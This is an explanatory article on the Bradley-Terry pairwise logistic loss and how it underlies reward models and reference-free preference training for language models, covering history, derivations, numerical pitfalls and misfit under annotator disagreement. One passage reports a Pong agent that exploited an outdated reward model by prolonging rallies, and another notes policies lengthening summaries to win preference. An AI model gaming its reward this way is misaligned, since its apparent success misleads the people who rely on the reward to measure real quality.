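# The Bradley-Terry pairwise logistic loss and the reference-free preference methods built on it

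## What learning from comparisons involves

The Bradley-Terry pairwise logistic loss is a formula for training a model to score items when the only evidence is comparisons between pairs of them. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model fits its training data, and training adjusts the model to reduce that number. This loss is small when the model scores the preferred item clearly higher than the other, and large when it scores the preferred item lower. It is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a model of choice between two items in 1952. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use it to train on people's judgments of which of two answers is better.

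### Why people compare answers instead of grading them

A grade carries more information than a preference, but grades had caused a good deal of trouble in food tasting, the field that brought Bradley to the subject. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) explained that some tasters spread their scores over the whole scale while others use only part of it, and that tasters with equally wide ranges may centre them in different places. A taster's scale also changes with the samples being tasted. Bradley quoted two food researchers who had repeatedly seen a wide gap between two samples shrink once a third, better sample was added. They called such a scale a "rubber yardstick" unless the taster has more than one fixed standard to anchor it.

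Comparing samples demands less of a taster than grading them. The taster attends to two samples and makes one qualitative decision, which also limits what Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, called sensory fatigue. However, the result does not show by how much one sample beat the other. Bradley accepted this in 1953, but thought that where differences are small and hard to detect, the extra precision of a grade may not be real.

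Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare short video clips of a simulated robot or a game for much the same reason. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they reported observing in their own work that it was far easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. Their experiment on this point was narrower, using labels that a computer generated from the task's true reward. Learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

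For a language model, one record has three parts: a prompt, written x; the chosen response, y_w (w for winning); and the rejected response, y_l (l for losing). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 comparisons in which the prompt is a post from the website Reddit and the responses are two summaries of it. One post in their paper comes from a young man who is about to go on a first date at the beach and would like tips. One summary mentions the date, the girl and the beach, and asks what to bring. Another mentions that the couple will cycle there and that he is nervous. If a labeller prefers the second, the record holds the post as x, the second summary as y_w and the first as y_l. It does not hold the labeller's reasons, or the strength of the preference, or any sign that the choice was close. (Christiano and colleagues did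 let people mark two clips as equally good, and counted such a label as half a vote for each.)

Comparison labels are noisy even when people make them carefully. On a subset of the summary comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers on the project agreed with one another 73% of the time, and that hired labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. A useful model of comparisons therefore has to predict how probable a preference is, rather than treat each label as proof that one response is better.

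### How a language model assigns probability to a response

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its log-likelihood is the logarithm of that product, which equals the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

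Suppose the prompt is "When does the bakery close on Sundays?" and the response is "At noon". The response is three tokens long, counting the marker that ends it. The figures below are invented.

| Token | Probability given what precedes it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| At | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| noon | 0.2 | −1.609 |
| end of response | 0.8 | −0.223 |
| Whole response | 0.08 | −2.526 |

If the model gives "six" a probability of 0.4, compared with 0.2 for "noon", and the other figures stay the same, then "At six" has a probability of 0.16 and a log-likelihood of −1.833. "At six" is twice as probable as "At noon", so their log-likelihoods differ by 0.693, the logarithm of 2. No token can have a probability above 1, so each further token either lowers the log-likelihood or leaves it unchanged. Long responses therefore tend to have lower log-likelihoods than short ones, regardless of quality.

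Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train a language model for a task. Developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts with human-written responses, and train the model to raise the log-likelihood of those responses. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that this method does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. They also noted that it raises the probability of every demonstration, including the poor ones. Comparisons supply a judgment of quality that demonstrations lack, so developers often train on them after supervised fine-tuning.

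In that second stage the language model is usually called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a system produces outputs, receives a number called a reward for each, and shifts towards outputs with higher rewards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) defines a policy as a map from each prompt to a probability distribution over responses, which is what a language model already is.

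A reward model supplies the reward. It is normally also a language model, with a small extra layer on top. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes how this layer turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number, the response's score.

A reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, and developers use it to measure how much training has changed the policy. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given prompt is the policy's log-likelihood minus the reference model's, averaged over the responses the policy would produce. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. If training has raised the probability of "At noon" from 0.08 to 0.16, the difference for that response is 0.693, and since the policy now produces it 16% of the time, it contributes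 about 0.11 to the average. Other responses must have lost probability, and those contribute negative amounts.

Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a fixed multiple of this log-likelihood difference from the reward, with the fine-tuned model as the reference. They did this to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model saw in training. Christiano and colleagues had already seen a policy move away from the behavior its reward model was trained on. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

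### From handwriting and chess to the Bradley-Terry model

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone described how to recover a scale from comparisons. An observer shown the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always prefer the same one. Thurstone proposed that each specimen's perceived quality fluctuates, and he defined the scale so that these fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The share of judgments in favour of one specimen then determines the distance between the two. In his simplest case, where perceived quality fluctuates equally for all specimens, a specimen preferred 76% of the time lies about one standard deviation above the other.

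Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what is now the Bradley-Terry model, as a way of rating chess players (some sources date the paper to 1928). In *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (English translation, 2001), he accepted the custom of ranking players by their number of wins when everyone plays everyone else equally often, but observed that it fails completely for a tournament that breaks off early. He gave each player a positive number for strength and set the probability of beating an opponent equal to the player's share of their combined strength, so a player of strength 3 has a three in four chance of beating a player of strength 1. Glickman (2013) explains in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)* that Zermelo then estimated the strengths by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed results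 most probable. Training with the pairwise logistic loss applies the same principle to a much larger model. Statisticians overlooked Zermelo's paper until the mid-1960s, according to David and Edwards (2001) in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*.

Bradley and Terry, who arrived at the formula independently, gave an example in 1952 using roast pork from hogs on three different diets. Each of two judges compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred the first diet in only one of its ten comparisons, and the second judge preferred it in seven. When the results were pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times and looked much alike, although each judge had leaned clearly one way. A single score per item hides such a disagreement by averaging over it, and the same can happen when many labellers contribute to one dataset.

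Bradley and Terry also recommended working with the logarithms of the strengths, in a passage that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000) quotes. These logarithms are now called scores. The probability of preferring one item to another is then σ(d), where d is the first item's score minus the second's and σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from his choice axiom, under which removing some options from a set leaves the relative odds of the remaining ones unchanged. If diners choose fish, beef and pasta with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the pasta runs out, they choose fish with probability 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that any complete set of choice probabilities obeying the axiom comes from one positive strength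 per option, and that with two options the result is the Bradley-Terry model. Because of Luce's work, some writers call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

None of this makes the logistic curve the only correct choice. Thurstone's approach leads to a curve based on the normal distribution, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually fit data almost equally well. Bradley compared choosing between them to choosing between logits and probits in biological assay, where either will generally do. He kept the logistic version because it had more extensions.

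### The route into machine learning

The pairwise approach was used to rank search results, partly using data from people's clicks, before anyone applied it to chatbots. Christiano and colleagues brought it to large neural networks in reinforcement learning. People watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one. A reward model was trained on these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, while a policy was trained on the reward model's predictions. On a set of simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task came close to those trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

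Stiennon and colleagues applied the procedure to text summarization. They fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries, trained a reward model on comparisons, then trained the policy against the reward model with the KL penalty. People preferred the summaries from their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. Part of the advantage came from length, since the policies had learned to write longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, length explained about a third of the gap between training on comparisons and supervised fine-tuning.

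*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) then applied the method to many kinds of instructions. Its InstructGPT models learned first from demonstrations and then from people's rankings of several outputs. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This comparison does not isolate what the preference data contributed, because GPT-3 had received neither the demonstrations nor the rankings.

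### Two uses of the loss

All three projects used comparisons to train a separate reward model, then used its scores to train the policy with reinforcement learning. But the pairwise logistic loss, −log σ(d), works the same way whatever produces the scores, so the policy can produce them itself. A response's score then comes from the policy's own log-likelihood, and the loss trains the policy directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In the bakery example, if "At noon" is the chosen response and the scores are the log-likelihoods themselves, the score difference is −0.693. This corresponds to a predicted probability of one third that a person would prefer "At noon", and training on the record raises that probability.

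In this second use, a method is called "reference-free" if it trains the policy directly on comparisons without a reference model in the loss. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, is not reference-free because it scores each response by how far its log-likelihood has moved from the reference model's. Raheja and Pochhi class Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) as reference-free. The loss for a separate reward model also contains no reference model, but calling that approach reference-free would be misleading because the reinforcement learning that follows usually adds one through the KL penalty.

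The plain reference-free loss scores each response by the policy's log-likelihood times a positive constant β, and has no other terms. Many other direct methods change this score, add a term to the loss, or compare more than two responses. Without that change, they reduce to the plain loss. Raheja and Pochhi describe two direct methods outside this family. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single responses labelled good or bad instead of from pairs.

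## Deriving and computing the loss

The derivation of the pairwise logistic loss assumes that each response has a single strength for its prompt and that the outcome of one comparison does not affect the outcome of another.

### From strengths to a loss

Let the two responses in a record have positive strengths p_w and p_l. The Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers y_w is then

P(y_w preferred) = p_w / (p_w + p_l)

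A neural network can output any real number, including negative ones, so its raw output cannot serve as a strength. The usual remedy is to treat the output as a score s and define the strength as p = e^s, which is always positive. Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by e^(s_w) gives

P(y_w preferred) = e^(s_w) / (e^(s_w) + e^(s_l)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_w − s_l))) = σ(d)

Strengths of 3 and 1 give scores of ln 3 ≈ 1.099 and 0, and σ(1.099) is again 0.75. The odds in favour of y_w are p_w/p_l = e^d, so the score difference d is the logarithm of the odds. Each extra unit of d multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

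If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(d) over its records. Maximum likelihood makes this product as large as possible. A product of many thousands of numbers below 1 is too small for a computer to store, but its logarithm is a manageable sum and peaks at the same scores. Reversing the sign, so that smaller is better, and dividing by the number of records n gives the training loss:

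loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ(d)

Each term also equals log(1 + e^(−d)), and Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both forms appear in the literature. He adds that the logarithm must be taken before averaging. Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to the observed preferences in two records, and another assigns 0.5 to both. The average probability is 0.5 for both models, but the average loss is 2.31 for the first and 0.69 for the second, because the logarithm heavily penalises a confident mistake.

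This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, set it up with one input per item. For a comparison of item i with item j, input i is 1, input j is −1 and the rest are 0. The weights are the items' scores, so the weighted sum is item i's score minus item j's.

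The loss leaves out the constant term used in ordinary logistic regression. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) explains that in sport this constant would measure home advantage. In a tasting, it would measure the advantage of the sample served first. The constant makes sense only if "first" refers to the order in which people saw the items. Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first, so the first item wins in every record. A constant fitted to such a dataset would grow without limit, lowering the loss on every record while carrying no information about the responses.

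### The same formula from noisy judgments

The formula also follows from Thurstone's idea of fluctuating impressions, with a different kind of noise. Suppose the impression of each response is its score plus random noise, X = s + ε, and the person prefers whichever response makes the stronger impression. Let the noise terms be independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many random values. The probability that Gumbel noise falls below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

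The impression of the rejected response then falls below t with probability exp(−p_l e^(−t)), where p_l is again e^(s_l). The impression of the chosen response has density p_w e^(−t) exp(−p_w e^(−t)) at t. The probability that the chosen response makes the stronger impression is the integral of the product of these two over all t. Writing u for e^(−t) turns it into an easy integral:

∫ p_w exp(−(p_w + p_l)u) du, from 0 to ∞, = p_w / (p_w + p_l)

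With Thurstone's normal noise, the difference between the two impressions is also normal. If scores are measured in a suitable unit, the probability of a preference is therefore Φ(d), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of the score difference d. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Paired comparison model* presents the Bradley-Terry model as Thurstone's with the logistic density in place of the normal one. The two curves differ most in the tails. On a badly misranked pair, the loss from the normal curve grows roughly with the square of the score difference, while the logistic loss grows only in proportion to it, so a mislabelled record distorts the fit less under the logistic loss.

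A good fit to pairwise data does not establish that the noise is Gumbel. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that other noise distributions give exactly the same probabilities for pairs. (With three options at a time, only the Gumbel distribution works.) Pairwise probabilities depend only on the distribution of the difference between the two noisy scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming only that this difference is logistic, with mean d and scale 1.

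That scale sets the unit of the scores. If the noise had scale c, the probability would be σ(d/c), and comparisons alone could not distinguish a large gap judged noisily from a small gap judged carefully. The Bradley-Terry model fixes c at 1, so noisier judgments produce smaller fitted differences. Two datasets about the same responses can therefore yield different gaps because one group of labellers was less careful.

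### What each pair contributes to training

Training needs the slope of the loss. Differentiating log(1 + e^(−d)) with respect to d gives

first derivative = −e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d)) = −σ(−d)

second derivative = σ(d) σ(−d)

The size of the first derivative, σ(−d), is the error weight. Since d is s_w − s_l, a gradient step (a small change in the direction that lowers the loss fastest) raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, in proportion to this weight. The lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe the weight as the observed outcome, 1, minus the predicted one, σ(d), which equals σ(−d). The slides also note that the Elo chess rating system makes the same update after each game, with a fixed step size.

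| Score difference d | Predicted probability σ(d) | Loss | Error weight σ(−d) | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.105 |

A pair misranked by 2 has about 7.4 times the influence on the scores of a pair ranked correctly by 2. The error weight never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the score gap slightly even for well-ranked pairs. It also never exceeds 1, which limits each pair's influence on the scores. Pairs with wrong labels are still a problem because, as the model improves, it ranks them opposite to their labels, and their error weights rise towards 1 while those of correctly labelled pairs shrink.

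The middle row is a useful benchmark because a model that gives every response the same score has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A newly initialised reward model often starts near this value. The plain reference-free loss may start far from it, because log-likelihoods differ widely between responses before any preference training.

The loss on fresh data will not fall to zero if people disagree. When people prefer one response to another 75% of the time, the best prediction is 0.75, which gives an average loss of 0.562. A model with a much lower loss on its training records has probably memorised some of them.

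Training changes the scores through the network's parameters, which the two responses share. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' scores, which list how much each score rises per unit change in each parameter. A small step of size η changes the score difference by about ησ(−d)‖g_w − g_l‖². This change is never negative, and its size depends on how differently the network represents the two responses. The same step changes the chosen response's score by about ησ(−d)(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l), which is negative when the gradients point in similar directions and g_l is sufficiently longer. In that case both scores fall, but the rejected response's score falls more.

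In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six Llama language models with DPO and found that the chosen response's score sometimes rose and sometimes fell from step to step, as did the rejected one's. They proved that if training has reached a strict minimum, adding a comparison with a very small weight does not reduce the score difference for that pair, but this guarantee does not cover the individual scores. This limit matters most when the scores are a policy's log-likelihoods, because a drop in the chosen response's score then means that the policy is less likely to produce that response.

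### Convexity in the scores

A function is convex if the line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Gradient descent on a convex function cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not also a global minimum. The pairwise logistic loss is convex in d because its second derivative, σ(d)σ(−d), is always positive. It is also convex in the scores because d, one score minus the other, is linear in them.

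Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, write out the second derivatives for a whole set of comparisons. If each score s_i moves in proportion to some number v_i, the curvature of the total loss in that direction is

Σ σ(d) σ(−d) (v_i − v_j)²

with one term per comparison of i with j. No term can be negative. The sum is zero only when the two members of every compared pair move together. If the comparisons link all the items, directly or through others, this leaves only the direction in which all scores move by the same amount. Hunter proved that the loss is strictly convex in every other direction exactly when such links exist, so it has at most one minimum apart from that common shift.

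The loss stays convex when a developer freezes a language model and trains only a linear layer on top, because each score is then a weighted sum of fixed numbers. It is generally not convex when the inner layers are trained too. For example, a toy network with two parameters, a and b, might give one pair a score difference of a × b. At both a = b = 2 and a = b = −2, the difference is 4 and the loss is 0.018. Halfway between, at a = b = 0, the loss is 0.693, well above 0.018, the most a convex loss could be there. A large network can have many separate solutions, and which one training reaches depends on the starting point and the order of the data.

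### Three items by hand

Suppose people prefer A to B in three of four comparisons and B to C in three of four, and nobody compares A with C. The total loss for the first pair, with d now standing for A's score minus B's, is

−3 log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

Its derivative is −3σ(−d) + σ(d). This is zero when σ(d) is three times σ(−d), so σ(d) = 0.75 and d = ln 3, or 1.099. The same calculation gives a gap of ln 3 between B and C. The gap between A and C is therefore 2 ln 3, or ln 9, so the model predicts that people will prefer A to C with probability 9/10.

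The 90% is easier to explain with odds. Hamilton and colleagues credit the statistician I. J. Good (1955) with deriving the Bradley-Terry model from the rule that odds multiply along a chain. If the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, they are 9 to 1 for A over C, which is 90%. Thurstone's normal curve, fitted to the same eight comparisons, gives about 91%. None of those comparisons was between A and C, so whether people's preferences chain together this way needs to be checked against data.

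Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give a check for such a fit: at the best scores, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The fitted strengths of A, B and C here are in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, so the expected wins are 4 × 9/12 = 3 for A, 4 × 3/12 + 4 × 3/4 = 4 for B, and 4 × 1/4 = 1 for C. These match the data.

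Gradient descent reaches the same answer. With all scores at zero, the expected number of wins under the model is 2 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. A actually won one more than expected, C won one fewer and B matched its expected number, so A's score rises, C's falls and B's stays at zero. With a step size of 0.5 on the total loss, A's score goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.755, then 0.895, and approaches 1.099. C's score is the negative of A's at every step.

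### What the comparisons leave undetermined

The fitted scores could be 1.099, 0 and −1.099, or 101.099, 100 and 98.901. The differences between scores are the same in both sets, so the predicted probabilities and the loss are too. Statisticians pick one set by convention, either setting one item's score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero. Wu and colleagues recommend the zero sum, which gives the smallest total variance across the estimated scores. Setting a badly chosen item's score to zero can make all the other scores look more uncertain than they are.

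The scores are much less constrained for language models, because people compare responses to the same prompt and no comparison links responses to different prompts. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that when no comparison crosses between two groups of items, no amount of data can rank an item in one group against an item in the other. The responses to each prompt form such a group, so a separate constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the loss.

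A reward model's scores include a constant for each prompt, which depends on the network's initialization and on how training on other prompts carries over. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore not evidence that the first response is better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* makes the related criticism that relative scores give no trustworthy threshold for accepting a response as good.

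The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must sum to 1, so a policy's log-likelihoods cannot all shift by the same constant. However, both responses in a record can still lose probability to responses that nobody has compared.

### When no finite fit exists

If someone compares A and B once and chooses A, the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. The loss is 0.127 at d = 2, 0.0067 at d = 5 and 0.000045 at d = 10. It keeps falling as d grows, so no finite pair of scores minimizes it.

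L. R. Ford (1957) found the exact condition under which a set of comparisons has a finite best fit. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Hunter explains that if one group won every comparison with the other, doubling the strength of all its members would leave the probabilities within each group unchanged and raise the probability of every result between the groups. Doubling again would raise the likelihood further, so it has no maximum. Each doubling adds ln 2 to the score of every member of the winning group.

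The model can lack a finite fit even when the comparisons link all the items. If A beats B once and B beats C once, the three are linked, but A has never lost, so its score grows without bound. If C also beats A, Ford's condition holds with only one comparison per pair. The best fit then gives all three the same score and predicts every comparison at 50%. Hunter encountered the problem when applying an extension of the model for races among many competitors to the 2002 NASCAR season. Four of the 87 drivers had finished last in every race they entered, and he had to remove them to get a finite fit.

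Repeated comparisons make the problem unlikely. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses a simple sufficient condition for avoiding it: the comparisons link all the items, and each compared pair has wins in both directions. The probability of meeting this condition approaches 1 as the number of comparisons per pair grows. In the three-item example with true probabilities of 75%, both pairs have wins in both directions 46% of the time with four comparisons per pair and 99% of the time with twenty.

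Preference datasets for language models often have just two responses per prompt and one judgment per pair. If each response had its own freely adjustable score, training on such a dataset would widen the gap between the scores in every pair without limit, but more and more slowly. With a fixed step size, each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds only about 2.3 to a large gap.

A network's shared parameters slow this down when records conflict, because widening the gap on one pair can narrow it on another. But the problem returns if the network is flexible enough to rank every training pair correctly. Doubling the weights of a reward model's last layer then doubles every score difference, which lowers the loss on every record without changing any ranking. A policy has no such layer to scale, and the log-likelihood of its chosen response cannot exceed zero, so an unlimited gap requires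 the rejected response's log-likelihood to fall without limit.

Developers can stop training early, or add a penalty on large scores, such as λ/2 times the sum of their squares. The Stanford slides note that this penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that scores follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The penalty keeps the fitted scores finite, but with one comparison per pair, they mostly reflect the penalty. For a single comparison, λ = 0.1 gives a score gap of 2.1 and a predicted probability of 89%, while λ = 0.01 gives a gap of 3.9 and a probability of 98%. The data are the same in both cases, so the size of a fitted gap is a poor measure of how strongly people prefer the chosen response.

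### Computing it without numerical errors

It is safest to subtract the scores before taking the exponential. Exponentiating each score separately, as in the formula with strengths, can easily underflow or overflow. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses have log-likelihoods of −300 and −302, ordinary values for a few hundred tokens, and β is 1. The difference is 2 and the correct loss is 0.127. But e^(−300) is too small for a standard 32-bit floating-point number, so both strengths round to zero and their ratio becomes 0/0. Scores above about 88 overflow instead.

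Subtracting first is not sufficient if the program then computes σ(d) and takes its logarithm as separate steps. At d = −200, σ(d) rounds to zero and the loss becomes infinite, although its true value is 200. An equivalent form avoids this:

−log σ(d) = max(−d, 0) + log(1 + e^(−|d|))

The exponent is never positive, so the exponential cannot overflow. Standard libraries provide a log-sigmoid function that handles extreme inputs. Lambert's example code passes the difference between the two scores to this function, then averages the negated results over the batch.

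Rounding the log-likelihoods before subtracting them can change the loss noticeably. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in training, can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512, so a log-likelihood near −300 could be off by 1. Programs should therefore sum the token log-probabilities and subtract the totals in 32-bit arithmetic.

Swapped labels are harder to notice than numerical failures because nothing crashes. Swapping one record's labels changes its loss from log(1 + e^(−d)) to log(1 + e^d), an increase of d. If a whole file's labels are swapped, the model learns to prefer the worse responses, but the training loss still falls normally and accuracy on held-out records from the same file looks good. Scoring a few pairs with an obvious right answer exposes the mistake. If only the evaluation data are swapped, accuracy drops below 50%.

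Some other mistakes produce a plausible but wrong loss. Averaging the score differences before applying the loss lets correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs cancel. Differences of 2 and −2, for example, give 0.693 instead of 1.127. Squashing each score into the range 0 to 1 beforehand keeps the difference below 1, so the loss cannot fall below 0.313. If one list of scores is stored as a column and the other as a flat list, many libraries subtract every rejected score from every chosen score in the batch without raising an error, which mixes prompts whose scores are not comparable.

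A short test catches several of these errors. Equal scores should give a loss of 0.693. Scores of 2 and 0 should give 0.127, and so should 102 and 100. Swapping 102 and 100 should give 2.127.

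## Checking whether the comparisons fit the model

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one score per response explains every comparison for a prompt, so its odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Real comparisons may not fit this assumption, because people disagree, overlook things, or judge different pairs by different standards. Training does not reveal the mismatch, since the loss still falls and the model still produces scores.

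### The preference rates in a dataset

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the records instead of assuming that scores exist. They treat each record as a random draw, with P(x, y, y′) as the probability of drawing prompt x with y chosen and y′ rejected. For any two responses that appear together, the data then fix a preference rate:

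ω(y over y′) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y))

The conditional preference distribution gives, for each pair of responses to a prompt, the rate at which one is chosen over the other among the records that compare them. If 18% of a prompt's records have A chosen over B and 6% have B chosen over A, the rate for A over B is 18/(18 + 6), or 0.75.

Scores can reproduce all the rates exactly when some positive function h satisfies

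P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every compared pair. The function h is the strength from the original model, and its logarithm is the score. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an equivalent condition that is easier to check: the log odds must add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C and C with A.

If a dataset has only two responses per prompt, freely adjustable scores can match any preference rates strictly between 0 and 1, so the Bradley-Terry model always fits within a prompt. Any misfit appears only because the network has to score similar responses similarly. Such a dataset can therefore neither confirm nor refute the Bradley-Terry assumption. Testing it directly takes at least three responses to the same prompt, compared in a loop (for example, A with B, B with C, and C with A), with several labels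 per pair.

### Drawing chosen and rejected responses independently

Pukdee and colleagues prove that preference rates follow the Bradley-Terry model whenever, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from a distribution p₊ and the rejected response comes independently from another distribution p₋. Each response's score is then log(p₊/p₋). Because the two responses are independent, the probability of a record is a product, so the ratio of the two orderings' probabilities splits into one factor for each response.

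| Response | p₊ | p₋ | Score log(p₊/p₋) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.099 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.609 |

Here A is chosen over B with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and B over A with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B. The odds are 5 to 1 for B over C and 15 to 1 for A over C, as the model requires.

A developer can make comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly by taking chosen responses from a strong language model and rejected ones from a weak one. The resulting score measures how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one. That difference includes habits of formatting or phrasing that no reader cares about, so a perfect fit does not mean that the score measures quality.

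Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for datasets in which someone produced the chosen response by editing the rejected one, since the two are then closely related. But dependence alone does not prove a misfit, because their converse theorem guarantees only that, when the preference rates follow the model, *some* independent distribution has the same rates. For example, a dataset that never pairs a response with itself breaks independence, because knowing that A was chosen rules out A as the rejected response, but its preference rates may still fit the model perfectly.

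### What the loss finds when no scores fit

When no scores reproduce the rates, minimising the loss leads to the closest Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the average, over compared pairs, of

ω log(ω/q) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω)/(1 − q)), where q = σ(d)

Minimizing the expected Bradley-Terry loss also minimizes the average KL divergence between the true preference rate ω and the predicted rate q, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. More data brings the fit closer to this minimum, but its predicted rates may still differ from the true ones.

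Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3, and the dataset contains all three pairs equally often. Each item wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one rival and 1/3 with the other, so all three have the same overall record. The best fit gives them equal scores and predicts 1/2 for every pair. Its loss stays at the equal-scores benchmark of 0.693. Predicting the true rates would lower the loss only to 0.637, so the loss curve alone is unlikely to reveal the problem.

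No individual has to be inconsistent to produce this cycle. Three annotators who rank the items A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B produce it exactly.

Changing how often each pair appears in the dataset changes the fit, even when people's preferences stay the same. If the pair A and B appears four times as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts 61% for A over B, reasonably close to the true 67%, but 44% for B over C, where the true rate is also 67%.

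Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data. They started with preference rates that followed known scores, then distorted the rates around three-way cycles without changing the closest Bradley-Terry model. As the number of records grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the learned scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 with the original rates and from 0.25 to 0.07 with the distorted ones. The average error in the predicted preference rates fell from 0.069 to 0.028 on the original data, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 on the distorted data. The remaining gap was mostly misfit, which more records could not remove.

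### Disagreement between annotators

Suppose 60% of annotators firmly prefer response A and 40% firmly prefer response B. The pooled preference rate is 0.6, so the fitted score gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The gap would be the same if every annotator found the two responses nearly equal and picked A 60% of the time. Favouring A does little harm when everyone is nearly indifferent, but when annotators are split, it gives 40% of people a response they firmly reject.

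Taking a majority vote before training makes the disagreement harder to see. If five annotators drawn from this population label each pair, A wins the vote 68% of the time, and the fitted gap rises to 0.77.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the labelling instructions. They prove that, when there is hidden context, scores fitted to the pooled comparisons rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average share of votes against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of uniformly random pairs, a freely adjustable score for each response, and a small penalty on large scores.

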